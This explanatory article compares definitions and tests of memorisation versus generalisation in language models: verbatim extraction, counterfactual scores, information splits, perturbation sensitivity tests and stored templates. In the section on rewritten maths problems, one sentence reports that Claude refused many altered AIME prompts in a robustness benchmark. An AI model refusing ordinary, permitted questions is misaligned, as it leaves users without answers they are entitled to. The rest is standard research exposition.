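# Whether memorised templates in language models blur memorisation and generalisation

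## What memorising and generalising mean

In machine learning, a model has memorised an item when its output on that item depends on the training data having included the item or near copies of it. A model generalises when it behaves correctly on inputs that were not in the training data. Learning theorists long treated the two as opposites. In the classical view, as *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes it, memorisation is a sign that a model has fitted noise and missed structure. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues against the old slogan that "generalization begins where memorization ends", on the grounds that many realistic tasks need both at once.

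Templates are hard to classify as either memorisation or generalisation. A template is a stored pattern with fixed parts, slots that can vary, and a rule for what to output given the contents of the slots. For example, the licence notice at the top of an open-source program keeps the same legal wording while the year and the owner's name change. A language model that has stored this wording from particular training texts can print the notice correctly for an owner who appears nowhere in the training data. Many tests for memorisation are based on the assumption that a small change to a memorised item sharply lowers performance (the Perturbation Sensitivity Hypothesis), but a model using a template may still perform well after such a change. Researchers have used several definitions of memorising and generalising, which give different answers about whether such a model has memorised, generalised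 or done both.

### Next-token prediction and unseen text

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Developers train it on a large body of text, adjusting its numerical weights again and again so that the token which actually came next gets a higher probability. The probability of a whole continuation y₁, y₂, …, yₙ after a prompt p is the product of the single steps:

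q(y | p) = q(y₁ | p) × q(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × q(yₙ | p, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

To generate text, a program either takes the most probable token at each step (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the tokens' probabilities.

This procedure does not distinguish memorising from generalising. The probability of the right next word in a sonnet can rise because the weights now store that sonnet or because they capture English grammar and metre, and training counts either change as progress. Researchers therefore hold some text back and measure performance on it. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained small models of about 112 million weights and compared their accuracy on training and held-out text. On C4, a collection of web pages, the models predicted 44.21% of tokens correctly in their training text and 27.90% in the held-out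 text. On English Wikipedia the figures were 66.35% and 49.55%. These gaps are wider because the models made 60 passes over the data, more than is usual for large training sets.

A gap like this indicates that the models memorised something, but it does not show which items. Held-out text is also not always new to the models. In the same study, some training and held-out news articles differed only in the style of a dash or quotation mark, or in whether the web address began with "http" or "https".

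### Reproducing a passage word for word

The most widely used definition of memorisation is based on whether a model can reproduce its training data word for word. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) count a string s as extractable with k tokens of context if a k-token string p comes directly before s in the training data and the model, given p, produces s by greedy decoding. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", it has memorised the number verbatim. In their experiments, s was always 50 tokens long, or about 25 English words. By that standard, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, had memorised at least 1% of its training set.

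How much training text a model recites depends heavily on the length of the prompt. On a sample weighted towards repeated passages, the 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of the strings when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. A model's failure to recite a passage from a short opening is therefore weak evidence that it retained nothing of the passage.

A model can also complete a passage correctly without having memorised it, because some text is easy to predict. Carlini and colleagues checked for this by giving the same prompts to GPT-2, whose training data came from a different collection. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them correctly, against 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on the passages. Its correct completions were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. A post from the Stanford AI Lab describes how Pythia 6.9B, an open model,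 continued a list of medical abbreviations exactly as in a passage that occurs once in its training data. This counts as verbatim memorisation under the definition, but a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before training reached that passage produced the same continuation.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, turn this kind of check into a statistical test. They collect N control passages that match the suspect passage in source, format and length but cannot have been in the training data, for instance because they are newer than the model. They then compute the model's probability for the suspect passage and for every control, and form the value

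(1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the suspect) / (N + 1)

If the value falls below a limit fixed in advance, such as 0.1%, predictability alone can't explain how probable the passage is, and the passage counts as memorised. In a test using Wikipedia entries and OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, the results depended heavily on the length of the ending the model had to reproduce. For endings of 10 tokens, the model exactly reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen passages, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation reflected its ability to complete text it had never seen. For endings of 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single control passage that was later found to overlap with the training data.

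The same comparison shows that some memorised text could not practically be extracted. For *The Da Vinci Code*, Cooper and colleagues set the threshold for memorisation at the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gives to any passage in a newer book by the same writer, excluding that book's quotations from older works. Passages covering 68.5% of the novel exceeded this threshold, but the model would reproduce only 12.3% of the novel word for word, with near certainty, within 100,000 attempts. They therefore use "extractable memorisation" only for text that exceeds the threshold and would appear within a realistic number of attempts.

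### Taking the item out of the training data

A more direct approach is to ask how the model would have performed without the item. Zhang and colleagues define the counterfactual memorisation of a training item x as

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x), given x in S] − E[M(A(S), x), given x not in S]

Here S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is the model trained on S, M measures performance (in the study, the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly), and E is the average over subsets and the randomness of training. The formula gives expected performance on x when x is in the training set, minus expected performance when it is not.

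Training a fresh pair of models for every item would take too much compute, so the researchers trained 400 models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents. For any document, about 100 of those models had seen it and about 300 had not, and the estimate is the difference between the two groups' average accuracy. A press release in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that models which had seen it got 65 percentage points more of its tokens right. Two automatically written notices about stock options, from a set identical except for the company, dates and prices, scored 0.036.

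The score is low because removing one notice from the training set leaves its near copies in, and the model can learn nearly the same text from them. Across some 38,000 news articles with near copies, the score fell as the number of copies rose (a correlation of −0.39), whereas recitation becomes more likely with repetition. A score near zero correctly describes the effect of removing one document, but it does not show that the wording of the notices owes nothing to stored text, since removing all the near copies at once might change the model's output completely. In the broad sense of memorisation, which counts near copies, a text can be memorised while its own counterfactual score is close to zero.

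The formula also extends to new inputs. Counterfactual influence is the effect of having x in the training set on performance for some other text x′. Templated texts show little of it, again because many similar training items share the effect and no single one accounts for much.

### Splitting the information in two

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object to recitation as a criterion on the ground that a model can output the answer to an addition problem without ever having seen the problem. They measure information instead. A model that predicts a text well makes it possible to write the text down in fewer bits, because probable tokens get short codes. Let H(x) be the length in bits of the shortest description of x without any aid, H(x | θ̂) the length with the trained model θ̂ to hand, and θ a reference model that stands in for the true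 source of the data. Then

total memorisation = H(x) − H(x | θ̂)

unintended memorisation = H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂)

generalisation = total memorisation − unintended memorisation

No algorithm can compute shortest descriptions exactly, so Morris and colleagues estimate them from the models' probabilities. When both models are available, they encode x with whichever gives it the higher probability. Suppose a sentence takes 200 bits to encode without a model, 40 with the reference model and 10 with the trained model. Total memorisation is 190 bits. The 30 bits that the trained model saves beyond the reference are unintended memorisation, and the other 160 count as generalisation. If the sentence took 60 bits with the trained model, it would be encoded with the reference instead, and unintended memorisation would be zero.

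The split between memorisation and generalisation depends on the reference. For strings of random tokens, the true distribution is known and serves as the reference, which gives a storage capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-type models. For real text, no one knows the true distribution. The substitute is either a model of the same size trained on the entire dataset, which includes the smaller training sets under study, or an "oracle", the model that compresses the evaluation text best, which may have many more weights. A passage common enough for the reference to have absorbed it therefore takes few bits to encode under both models and counts as generalisation. The rationale is that if a text is all over the web, its high probability is a property of the source. But "generalisation" in this sense includes text the model recites, and it differs from correct behaviour on unseen inputs.

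### Generalisation over a stated range

A claim that a model generalises is incomplete without a specified set of possible inputs, R. Generalisation over R is the model's average performance on members of R that were not in the training data. The same model can generalise well over one set and poorly over another.

The least demanding test of generalisation uses new draws from the same source, such as more news articles from the same sites or more sums from the same generator. Classical learning theory covers this case, and its guarantees assume that every example is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Black Box* that web text, which mixes sources and qualities, does not fit this assumption. A more demanding test uses inputs of a new kind, such as problems whose structure differs from anything in training. *Are Large Language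 Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) ties intelligence to this second kind of generalisation, which means applying limited experience to "structurally novel situations", and notes that memorisation can yield impressive results on tasks similar to the training tasks. A model with a perfect score on new draws may still fail on a new kind of input, and both results would be accurate measures of its generalisation.

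Memorisation relates a model to particular items in its training set, while generalisation relates it to inputs outside that set. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) scores memorisation string by string within the training set, and learning by performance on unseen strings from the same language. A model can do both or neither. An untrained model with random weights has memorised nothing and generalises to nothing, while one that prints a stored licence notice for a new owner has done both. For certain tasks, theorists have proved that good generalisation requires some memorisation.

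### Four cases under each definition

Four examples show how the definitions differ. The first is a famous poem, such as Shakespeare's first sonnet, with its opening lines as the prompt. The second is a software licence header with a year and a name that never occurred together in the training data. The third is the problem of counting the ways to choose a committee of 4 from 11 people (the answer is 330), when the training data contained the same problem with other numbers. The fourth is the sentence "Paris is the capital of France". The verdicts below follow from the definitions, assuming the model always gives the right output.

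| Definition | Famous poem | Licence header, new year and name | Counting problem, new numbers | "Paris is the capital of France" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim memorisation | Yes | Yes for the fixed wording; no for the header as a whole | No, the text was not in the data | Yes by the letter, but far below 50 tokens |
| Matched comparison (Cooper and colleagues) | Yes, against unseen verse | Yes, if the tolerance allows for the changed words | No claim; the answer is too short | No claim, unless the controls are facts newer than the model |
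| Counterfactual memorisation, one copy removed | Near zero | Undefined for the new header; near zero for each old one | Undefined for the new version; near zero for each old one | Near zero |
| The same, all near copies removed | High | High | Depends on whether other problems teach the method | High, if no other text implies the fact |
| Information split (Morris and colleagues), broad reference model | Mostly generalisation | Mostly generalisation | Generalisation | Generalisation |
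| Generalisation over a stated range | Not tested; the input is not new | Yes, over years and names | Yes, over numbers | Yes, over new phrasings of the question; no evidence about other capitals |

Two rows of the table do not classify the sonnet as memorised, even though a poem should be the easy case. One row considers the effect of removing a single copy, which leaves hundreds of others on the web. The other uses a reference model, which was also trained on the web and so predicts the sonnet as well as the model under test does. If the reference model had not been trained on the sonnet, the same formula would count most of the sonnet's bits as unintended memorisation.

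Zhang and colleagues name "Paris is a city in France" as an example of the common knowledge that their measure should leave out, and it does. But no rule of grammar or geography lets a model work out "Paris" from "France", so it can only have learned the fact from its training text, however many texts contained it. The model may still be flexible in recognising the question when the wording is unfamiliar.

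In the licence header example, the model has memorised the wording and generalised across names and years, so both terms apply. The counting problem is harder to classify because the right answer for new numbers could come from a general grasp of combinations or from a stored recipe for this one kind of question. A single correct answer is not enough to distinguish the two under any of the definitions in the table.

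### Where the measures disagree

In 2024 the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) could still describe the relation between counterfactual memorisation and the other types as unexplored. Ghosh and colleagues have since applied three measures to the same training runs. Their "recollection" measure counts a string as memorised once the model's loss on it (its prediction error) falls below a fixed threshold. Their counterfactual measure compares the loss with that of a second model that trains without the string, at the same point in training. Their own proposal, contextual memorisation, compares it with the best loss the second model ever reaches:

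contextual score = (best loss without the string − loss with it) / best loss without the string

The best loss is never higher than the loss at any given moment, so contextual memorisation never starts earlier or scores higher than counterfactual memorisation. The contextual measure is meant to avoid mistaking learning for memorisation. A German speaker and an English speaker may both recite a German paragraph perfectly, but the German speaker could have guessed much of it, so relies less on memory.

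The strings came from artificial languages with a known grammar, which let the researchers control how often each one occurred. They trained Mistral-7B, an open model, and tracked three strings of decreasing frequency. By recollection, the model memorised the most frequent string first, after 6 passes over the data, and the others after 10 and 12. The counterfactual and contextual measures gave the reverse order. A frequent string shares more grammar rules with the rest of the data, so a model that never sees it still predicts it well, and the threshold for calling it memorised is higher under these measures. The reversal did not hold in every language tested. With larger training sets, recollection rose while counterfactual and contextual memorisation fell, so whether more data means more memorisation also depends on the measure.

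Ghosh and colleagues prefer the contextual measure because it separates memorisation from learning. It probably does in their artificial languages, where the strings share a grammar. But ordinary texts can also share wording. A licence header is easy to predict even if its own copy is not in the training set, because thousands of other headers contain the same sentences. The best loss without that copy is therefore low and the score is near zero, so the score doesn't show whether the model learned a rule from many strings or stored wording from many copies.

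A measure that needs less computation has a related difficulty. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) counts an ending as memorised only if it is probable after its own opening and much less probable after openings drawn at random from the training data. The second condition excludes endings that are common everywhere, such as the name "John Doe", which may follow "The murder was committed by" for that reason alone. With large Llama and OPT models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier criteria would label memorised failed the new one. Its scores correlate with counterfactual memorisation at 0.71, though on only 50 passages and in a small model. The metric still doesn't exclude endings that follow from their openings by rule. "330" is rare after a random opening and nearly certain after the committee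 problem, whether the model calculates the answer or has memorised it.

The sharpest dispute is over whether reciting training text is evidence of memorisation. Morris and colleagues trained models on growing sets of deduplicated web text. As the sets grew, the share of training passages the models could complete fell until it nearly equalled the share for unseen test passages. They concluded that, with enough data, generalisation explains all successful extraction. Cooper and colleagues reply that near copies of training text contaminate the passages such work treats as unseen, and that a negative result from one extraction procedure cannot discredit a calibrated result from another. Both sets of measurements can be correct, because an average passage that occurs once in a huge dataset may well leave no trace beyond what the model could predict anyway, while much-copied books leave a large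 one. But if a test passage is another instance of a template in the training data, a model can complete both training and test passages from the same stored wording, so equal completion rates would not prove generalisation.

Researchers decide how close a passage must be to count as a near copy. For books, Cooper and colleagues allow a difference of up to five tokens in a passage of 50. The committee problem with two new numbers and a new answer could easily fall within that distance of a version in the training data, even though the old answer would now be wrong. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that researchers keep to simple distance measures and small tolerances partly because nobody has a good measure of similar meaning that detects memorisation without also counting generalisation.

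## How sensitivity tests look for memorised content

Most measures described so far need the training data, the model's probabilities or hundreds of newly trained models. Outside researchers usually have none of these for a commercial model, but they can still run sensitivity tests, in which they change the model's input and infer memorisation from how sharply its performance falls.

Djiré, Kaboré and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization or Interpolation?*, call the assumption behind these tests the Perturbation Sensitivity Hypothesis. If a model has memorised an item in a given task, small changes to the input will sharply lower its performance on that item. A memorised continuation depends on a particular opening, so changing the opening should stop the model from producing it. A model that has learned a general pattern can draw on many clues in the input, so its performance should decline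 gradually as the changes increase. Djiré and colleagues call this second case interpolation.

A test of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, illustrates the contrast. One prompt was a speech from Shakespeare's *Cymbeline*, and the other was a BBC report about a humpback whale near Jersey, published after the model's release. GPT-4o's continuation of the speech got abruptly worse once the perturbation rate passed 2%, while its continuation of the news report got worse more steadily.

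Another illustration from Djiré and colleagues, using an Amazon model, is less convincing. After some perturbation, the model could no longer complete a Harry Potter passage but could still complete a Wikipedia text about Albert Einstein. They count the Einstein text as interpolation, yet they also name Wikipedia as a key source of training data for most models. The model may have memorised the facts of Einstein's life from many texts, in which case damaging one sentence would leave plenty of other cues for recalling them.

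### From perturbed prompts to a verdict

Their test is called PEARL (Perturbation Analysis for Revealing Language Model Memorization). For a passage x, it works as follows:

1. Split the passage into an opening, which becomes the prompt, and an ending, which becomes the reference output. For tasks with no ready-made reference, such as summarising, use the model's answer to the unaltered input.
2. Damage the prompt at rising strengths. PEARL converts the text to bits, flips some of them and converts the result back to text. Flipping one bit of the letter "a", for example, can turn it into "c" or "q". The experiments used strengths from 0 to 5, where the number is the percentage of tokens changed.
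3. Run the model 10 times at each strength, since a single output may be unrepresentative.
4. Score how close each output comes to the reference, and average the scores at each strength k to get sₖ.
5. Find the largest drop between neighbouring strengths: sensitivity(x) = max over k of (sₖ − sₖ₊₁).
6. Classify the passage as memorised if its sensitivity exceeds a threshold α.

The printed formula defines sₖ as an average distance from the reference. Distance goes up when performance gets worse, so the largest "drop" in distance would be the largest improvement. The scores in the paper's appendix mostly go down as the perturbation gets stronger, which is consistent with a measure of performance. The steps above treat them as performance scores.

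The following numbers are invented to show the calculation.

| | No perturbation | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Text B | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.09 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the test flags text A as memorised but not text B. It measures how abruptly the score falls, regardless of the total drop. A text whose score fell by 0.15 at each of five steps would not count as memorised, even though its score fell by 0.75 in total.

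Some of the real scores look like text A. On a Bible passage from Psalm 65, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.65 to 0.18 at the first strength and stayed low. Others are much less regular. On one Python problem the scores were 0.56, 0.19, 0.72, 0.19, 0.13 and 0.14, and the sensitivity of 0.53 is the drop from 0.72 to 0.19. The hypothesis doesn't explain why the score recovered to 0.72, so chance variation probably contributed to the verdict. Taking the largest of five differences makes this more likely, because a single unusual average can produce a high value.

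### Results on known and suspected training texts

Djiré and colleagues first tried PEARL on a version of Pythia with 410 million weights. They drew 1,000 passages from the Pile, Pythia's original training data, and trained the model on them several more times to force memorisation. For comparison, they drew 1,000 passages from RefinedWeb, which does not overlap with the Pile. They chose a threshold of 0.2 because it gave a false positive rate of only 4% on RefinedWeb.

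After the tenth extra pass, the test flagged more than 20% of the Pile passages and about 2% of the RefinedWeb passages. The Pile figure rose during the extra training while the RefinedWeb figure stayed low, as expected under the hypothesis. A threshold of 0.4 removed the false positives but also flagged fewer Pile passages.

PEARL therefore rarely flagged unseen text, but it also left most of the passages Pythia was retrained on unflagged. If every Pile passage counts as memorised and every RefinedWeb passage as not memorised, a 20% hit rate and a 2% false positive rate mean that PEARL classifies 59% of an evenly mixed set correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. PEARL may perform better than this, since Pythia may not have memorised every passage it was retrained on. But no independent check established which passages Pythia had memorised, so the experiment can't distinguish memorised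 passages that PEARL missed from passages that were never memorised.

A smaller experiment also used a second measure, the adversarial compression ratio, which counts a text as memorised if a much shorter prompt can make the model produce it. Computing this ratio requires access to the model's internals. Of 100 famous quotations, PEARL flagged 16 and the compression measure flagged 15, including only half of those PEARL flagged.

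Larger versions of Pythia produced more flags. At the threshold of 0.2, the count was 110 for the model with 410 million weights, 171 for the one with 1.4 billion and 259 for the one with 6.9 billion. Other work has also found more memorisation in larger models. However, a larger model may complete the undamaged passages better, so its score can fall further.

For GPT-4o, whose training data is not public, Djiré and colleagues took 100 items each from HumanEval (a public set of Python problems), the Bible and the *New York Times*. They chose thresholds using LBPP, a set of Python problems that appeared after the model's release. The number of flagged items depended heavily on the threshold:

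| Threshold | HumanEval | Bible | *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 60 | 42 | 5 |
| 0.24 | 30 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.29 | 23 | 2 | 0 |

The evidence is strongest for HumanEval, which still has 23 flagged items at the strictest threshold. For the Bible, a modest change in the threshold removes nearly all the cases. Djiré and colleagues also present the newspaper result as evidence that GPT-4o's training data included *New York Times* articles, but 5 flags in 100 is close to the 4% false positive rate they accepted for Pythia. The thresholds also came from code, so the false positive rate may be different for news or seventeenth-century English.

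Even with a threshold of 0.29, the test flagged two of the LBPP problems, which should be new to the model. For one of them, the score fell by at most 0.25, which is below the threshold. Its reported sensitivity of 0.29 matches a rise from 0.32 to 0.62, so the calculation seems to have ignored the direction of the change.

When the researchers asked GPT-4o to summarise the items instead of completing them, only 6 of the flagged items stayed flagged. A model can usually summarise a passage well despite a few damaged characters, even if it has memorised the passage. Low sensitivity on one task is therefore weak evidence of whether the model can recite the same text. This doesn't contradict the hypothesis, which applies to a particular task.

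### Paraphrased prompts and renamed variables

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, applied the same procedure to 19 benchmarks and 8 open code models with 7 to 33 billion weights. They used perturbations that a human would ignore or not notice. For problems in plain language, another language model produced five paraphrases, which the researchers ordered by distance from the original. For inputs that contained code, they gave random names to a growing number of variables, which leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. They collected three answers at each perturbation strength and ran the procedure three times.

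One study calls a model's measured sensitivity its "memorisation advantage", meaning the gap between its performance on material it has seen and on similar material it has not. The study compares these sensitivity scores across models and across benchmarks. If one model scores unusually high on a benchmark, it may have seen that benchmark in training. If scores on one benchmark are unusually high compared with others, that benchmark may have leaked into training data more widely.

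| Task | Perturbation | Usual sensitivity | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code from a description | Paraphrase | Below 0.4 | StarCoder near 0.8 on APPS; higher scores for all models on MBPP |
| Writing tests for code | Renamed variables | 0.4 to 0.7 | None |
| Repairing programs | Renamed variables | 0.5 to 0.8 | Defects4J at 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Detecting security flaws | Renamed variables | 0.4 to 0.8 | CVEFixes below 0.1 |
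| Summarising code | Renamed variables | Below 0.3 | None |

StarCoder, a model with 15 billion weights, had a high score on APPS, a set of 10,000 programming problems known to have been in its training data. This is the clearest apparent success. The other models scored much lower on APPS, so the difficulty of the problems alone cannot explain the result.

StarCoder's training data also included CodeContest, a set of problems from programming competitions. Yet Djiré and colleagues single out only APPS, and they describe StarCoder's score there as far from its scores on the other code-writing benchmarks, which include CodeContest. This suggests that exposure in training is not enough to produce high sensitivity. StarCoder may have memorised one set and not the other, or both in different ways, but the sensitivity scores do not show which.

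The low scores are more surprising. Defects4J, a collection of 854 real bugs from Java projects, has been public since 2014, and researchers have long suspected that it is in the training data of code models. ConDefects, another set of faulty programs, dates from 2023. ConDefects had a median of about 0.7 and the highest scores of the repair benchmarks for most models, although Defects4J should score higher if sensitivity tracks exposure. CVEFixes, a collection of patches for publicly catalogued security flaws, had the lowest scores in the study, even though it is also suspected to be in the training data.

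The researchers conclude that the models may have generalised from these two benchmarks, but also suggest that heavy repetition in training could make memorised items more tolerant of noise. The CVEFixes result may have a simpler explanation. A model that called every program vulnerable would give the same answer before and after any renaming, so its sensitivity would be zero. A low score means that performance did not change, which can happen when the model is always right or always wrong, so the score has to be read together with the model's accuracy on the original inputs.

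High scores are also ambiguous. Djiré and colleagues name two possible causes of high sensitivity: memorisation and "knowledge gaps", where the model has not learned enough about a problem to cope with a variant of it. All eight models were sensitive when they wrote tests, on all three benchmarks for that task. The models are unlikely to have all memorised the three benchmarks and relied on them to the same degree. Djiré and colleagues interpret the high sensitivity as a sign that writing tests is a harder task to generalise on.

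### Comparing memorised and unmemorised sequences

A more direct way to check the hypothesis is to sort sequences by whether a model can recite them, then alter both groups equally. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Frequency* with about 10,000 sequences from the Pile. Each sequence had a 32-token prompt and a 32-token continuation, and they counted it as memorised if the model reproduced more than half of the neighbouring token pairs in the continuation. When they replaced 30 of the 32 prompt tokens, Pythia 12B's average score fell by 0.6 on the memorised sequences and by 0.01 on the others.

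Much of this difference follows from how the groups were formed, so it supports the hypothesis less strongly than it appears to. The unmemorised sequences started with scores of at most 0.5, so their scores could not have fallen by 0.6. Replacing 30 of 32 tokens is also a large change, and almost any way of producing the right continuation would fail with so little of the prompt left.

In the same experiments, sensitivity also seemed to depend on the kind of text. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues divided the sequences by redundancy, which is high when many of the tokens are predictable from the rest. With 16 tokens changed, the score fell by 0.16 for low-redundancy text and by 0.08 for high-redundancy text. About 79% of the memorised sequences had low redundancy, so part of the apparent effect of memorisation may come from low redundancy. A test that compares Bible verses with news reports, or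 one benchmark with another, has to allow for differences in redundancy.

Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, disturbed the internal states of open models from six families instead of changing their prompts. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model reproduced all 32 tokens of the continuation, and as unmemorised if it got none of them right. They added random noise to the output of the first layer, at between 10% and 50% of the typical size of the values there, and compared the noisy run with a clean run, layer by layer.

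The noise disrupted the early layers, but the later layers partly returned to their normal state. The recovery was weaker for memorised sequences, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these sequences depend on more sensitive pathways through the model. This result supports the hypothesis better than the prompt experiment does, because similarity to the clean run is not limited by how well the model did at the start. But the result compares averages for two extreme groups and leaves out every continuation that the model got partly right. A stored template that the model fills with new details would often be among those.

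### Mathematics problems with new numbers

Researchers use a similar test to find out whether a model can reason or has memorised answers. They take a problem from a public benchmark, change the numbers or the wording, and compare accuracy on the old and new versions. For the committee problem in the previous section, the new version might ask for a committee of 3 from 12 people, so the answer changes from 330 to 220. A model that has memorised "330" will get the new version wrong. The benchmarks Functional MATH and GSM-Symbolic turn existing problems into templates and generate new versions from them.

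Bit-flip and renaming tests keep the correct output the same, but these benchmarks usually change it, so a model can't succeed by ignoring the rewrite. The usual measure is the gap in average accuracy between the original and rewritten versions, rather than the largest drop for a single item. The rewrites are meant to keep the original solution method valid, whereas hard perturbations make it fail.

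*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Google's Minerva models, contains an early sensitivity test. The researchers chose 20 problems from MATH, a collection of school competition problems, that the version with 62 billion weights had answered correctly, and edited the wording or numbers by hand. The model was not clearly less accurate on the edited problems, and the researchers took this as a sign of minimal memorisation. With only 20 problems, the test could have detected a large effect but not a small one.

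Minerva's developers also searched the training data. For the 100 problems that the model most consistently answered correctly, they inspected the 250 closest matches among the mathematical web pages and found none of the problems. This makes it unlikely that Minerva had memorised those questions. However, many of the matches were from homework-help sites with other questions and worked solutions. A model could have stored a procedure for each common type of question from such sites, and would then do equally well on the original problem and a version with different numbers.

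Later researchers automated the rewriting, which introduced errors. In *RePro*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) checked the problems produced by three earlier methods. Between 87.10% and 95.14% of the new answer keys were correct on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and between 79.99% and 87.36% were correct on MATH. The best of the three methods, VarBench, draws new values for the numbers in a problem and calculates the answer with a program. Even with VarBench, mistakes in the answer keys would make a model that solved every rewritten MATH problem appear to have lost almost 13 percentage points, which could be mistaken for a sign of memorisation.

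Zhou and colleagues keep a rewritten problem only if a computer can prove its answer. One language model rewrites the problem, another translates it into Lean (a formal language for mathematics), and a third searches for a proof, which Lean then checks. The method produced usable problems for 88.31% of the GSM8K items and 59.16% of the MATH items they tried. Several of the 13 open models they tested (0.5 to 14 billion weights) still lost accuracy on the verified problems.

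Zhou and colleagues say only that this "may partly reflect memorization effects", and their caution is justified because their rewrites can change a problem's logical structure, constraints and story as well as its numbers. They instruct the rewriting model to keep the difficulty the same, but a proof that the answer is correct does not show that the new problem is no harder. Moreover, the proof applies to the Lean version of the problem, and a language model checks whether that version matches the original wording.

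A model can be sensitive to changes in a prompt for reasons unrelated to memorisation. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 fixed text transformations to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Most of the leading commercial models it covers were largely unaffected, while the average accuracy of open models fell by up to 54%. Some failures came from the way the altered text split into tokens. Claude, the exception among the leading models, refused to answer many of the altered prompts, and a refusal lowers the score as much as a failed attempt to recall an answer.

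*FormInv* (2026) tests whether models give consistent answers to equivalent statements of the same theorem. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 86% accurate but consistent on only 50% of the theorems, while DeepSeek V3 was 96.4% accurate and consistent on 82%. The paper treats consistency as what separates real mathematical understanding from recognising surface patterns. But occasional random errors could produce similar figures. If each theorem had five versions and errors were independent, a model with 86% accuracy would get all five right 47% of the time, and one with 96.4% accuracy would do so 83% of the time. A model could therefore be this inconsistent without having memorised any particular wording.

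### What a sensitive or robust result implies

The Perturbation Sensitivity Hypothesis is that if a model has memorised an item, its performance on that item is sensitive to perturbation. Users of the tests often need to reason in the other direction, from an observed result to its cause.

Even if models are sensitive on items they have memorised, a sensitive model has not necessarily memorised the item. A model that knows a programming technique only slightly may solve a problem in its usual wording and fail on a paraphrase, without ever having seen that problem. The test would then give a false positive, because the model is generalising weakly. To support the conclusion that a model has memorised an item, researchers need to know how sensitive the same model is to comparable items it has not seen. Djiré and colleagues make this comparison for Pythia using RefinedWeb, which is why their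 Pythia result is easier to interpret than their results for the Bible or the *New York Times*.

Even when a test has a low false positive rate, the chance that a flagged passage is memorised depends on how common memorisation is among the passages tested. Taken at face value, the figures from the Pythia experiment mean that the test flags 20% of memorised passages and 2% of others. If the model has memorised half of the passages tested, 91% of the flagged ones are memorised, but if it has memorised one in a hundred, only 9% are.

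A model's robustness proves that it has not memorised the item only if the hypothesis holds without exception. The available evidence shows an average difference, which allows for many exceptions. On the same Pythia figures, if the model has memorised half of the passages, the absence of a flag lowers the probability that it has memorised a given passage only from 50% to 45%. The absence of a flag is therefore nearly uninformative, whereas a flag would be strong evidence of memorisation.

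Concluding that a model has "generalised" because it has "not memorised" requires a further inference. A model that answers correctly on altered inputs generalises over that range of changes, but it may still rely on memorised text. For example, a test that varied only the year and owner in the stored licence notice would find no drop in performance.

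## Stored patterns with fixed parts and slots

How often sensitivity tests mislead depends partly on how much memorised content is stored as templates, like the licence notice. Several studies have found model output that templates would explain, but it is harder to show that a model has actually stored a template. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers control the training data.

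### Slots, output rules and coverage

A template T consists of a pattern P made of fixed tokens and slots, a set V of contents that the slots accept, and a rule f that gives an output for any contents v. If P(v) is the text that results from putting v into the slots, then

coverage(T) = {P(v) : v in V}

For every input P(v) in its coverage, the template gives the output f(v). The definition does not require f(v) to be right.

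The MIT licence, common in open-source software, has a copyright line such as "Copyright (c) 2019 Jane Smith", followed by a grant of permission in standard wording. The word "Copyright" and its symbol are fixed, and the year and the name are slots. The output rule prints the grant of permission whatever the slots contain. The template covers copyright lines for owners who appear nowhere in the training data. It also covers lines from commercial programs whose owners grant no such permission, and there the output is wrong.

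A numbered list needs a different output rule. The template's fixed parts are the full stop after each number and the line break after each item, and its slots hold the current number n and the item's text. When an item ends, the rule starts a new line with n + 1. The template covers lists on any subject and, if the rule really adds one, lists longer than any in the training data. It also covers a list of hotel floors that skips 13, where it wrongly outputs 13 after 12.

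A neural network has no explicit list of patterns, so saying that it has stored a template is a claim about its behaviour and where that behaviour came from. If it has stored one, it should give the template's output even for slot contents that never occurred in training. A model trained without the texts that share the pattern should lack this ability.

A verbatim copy is a template with no slots. The term "near copy" instead describes a relation between two texts. For example, Jane Smith's notice is a near copy of every other MIT notice. A model can output a near copy by filling in a template or by recalling one imperfectly stored text. With imperfect storage, the differences would fall in arbitrary places, whereas a template changes only the parts that vary across the training texts.

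Grammatical constructions such as "the more …, the more …" also have fixed words and slots. But the speaker chooses what goes in the slots, so a construction has no output rule that determines what comes next.

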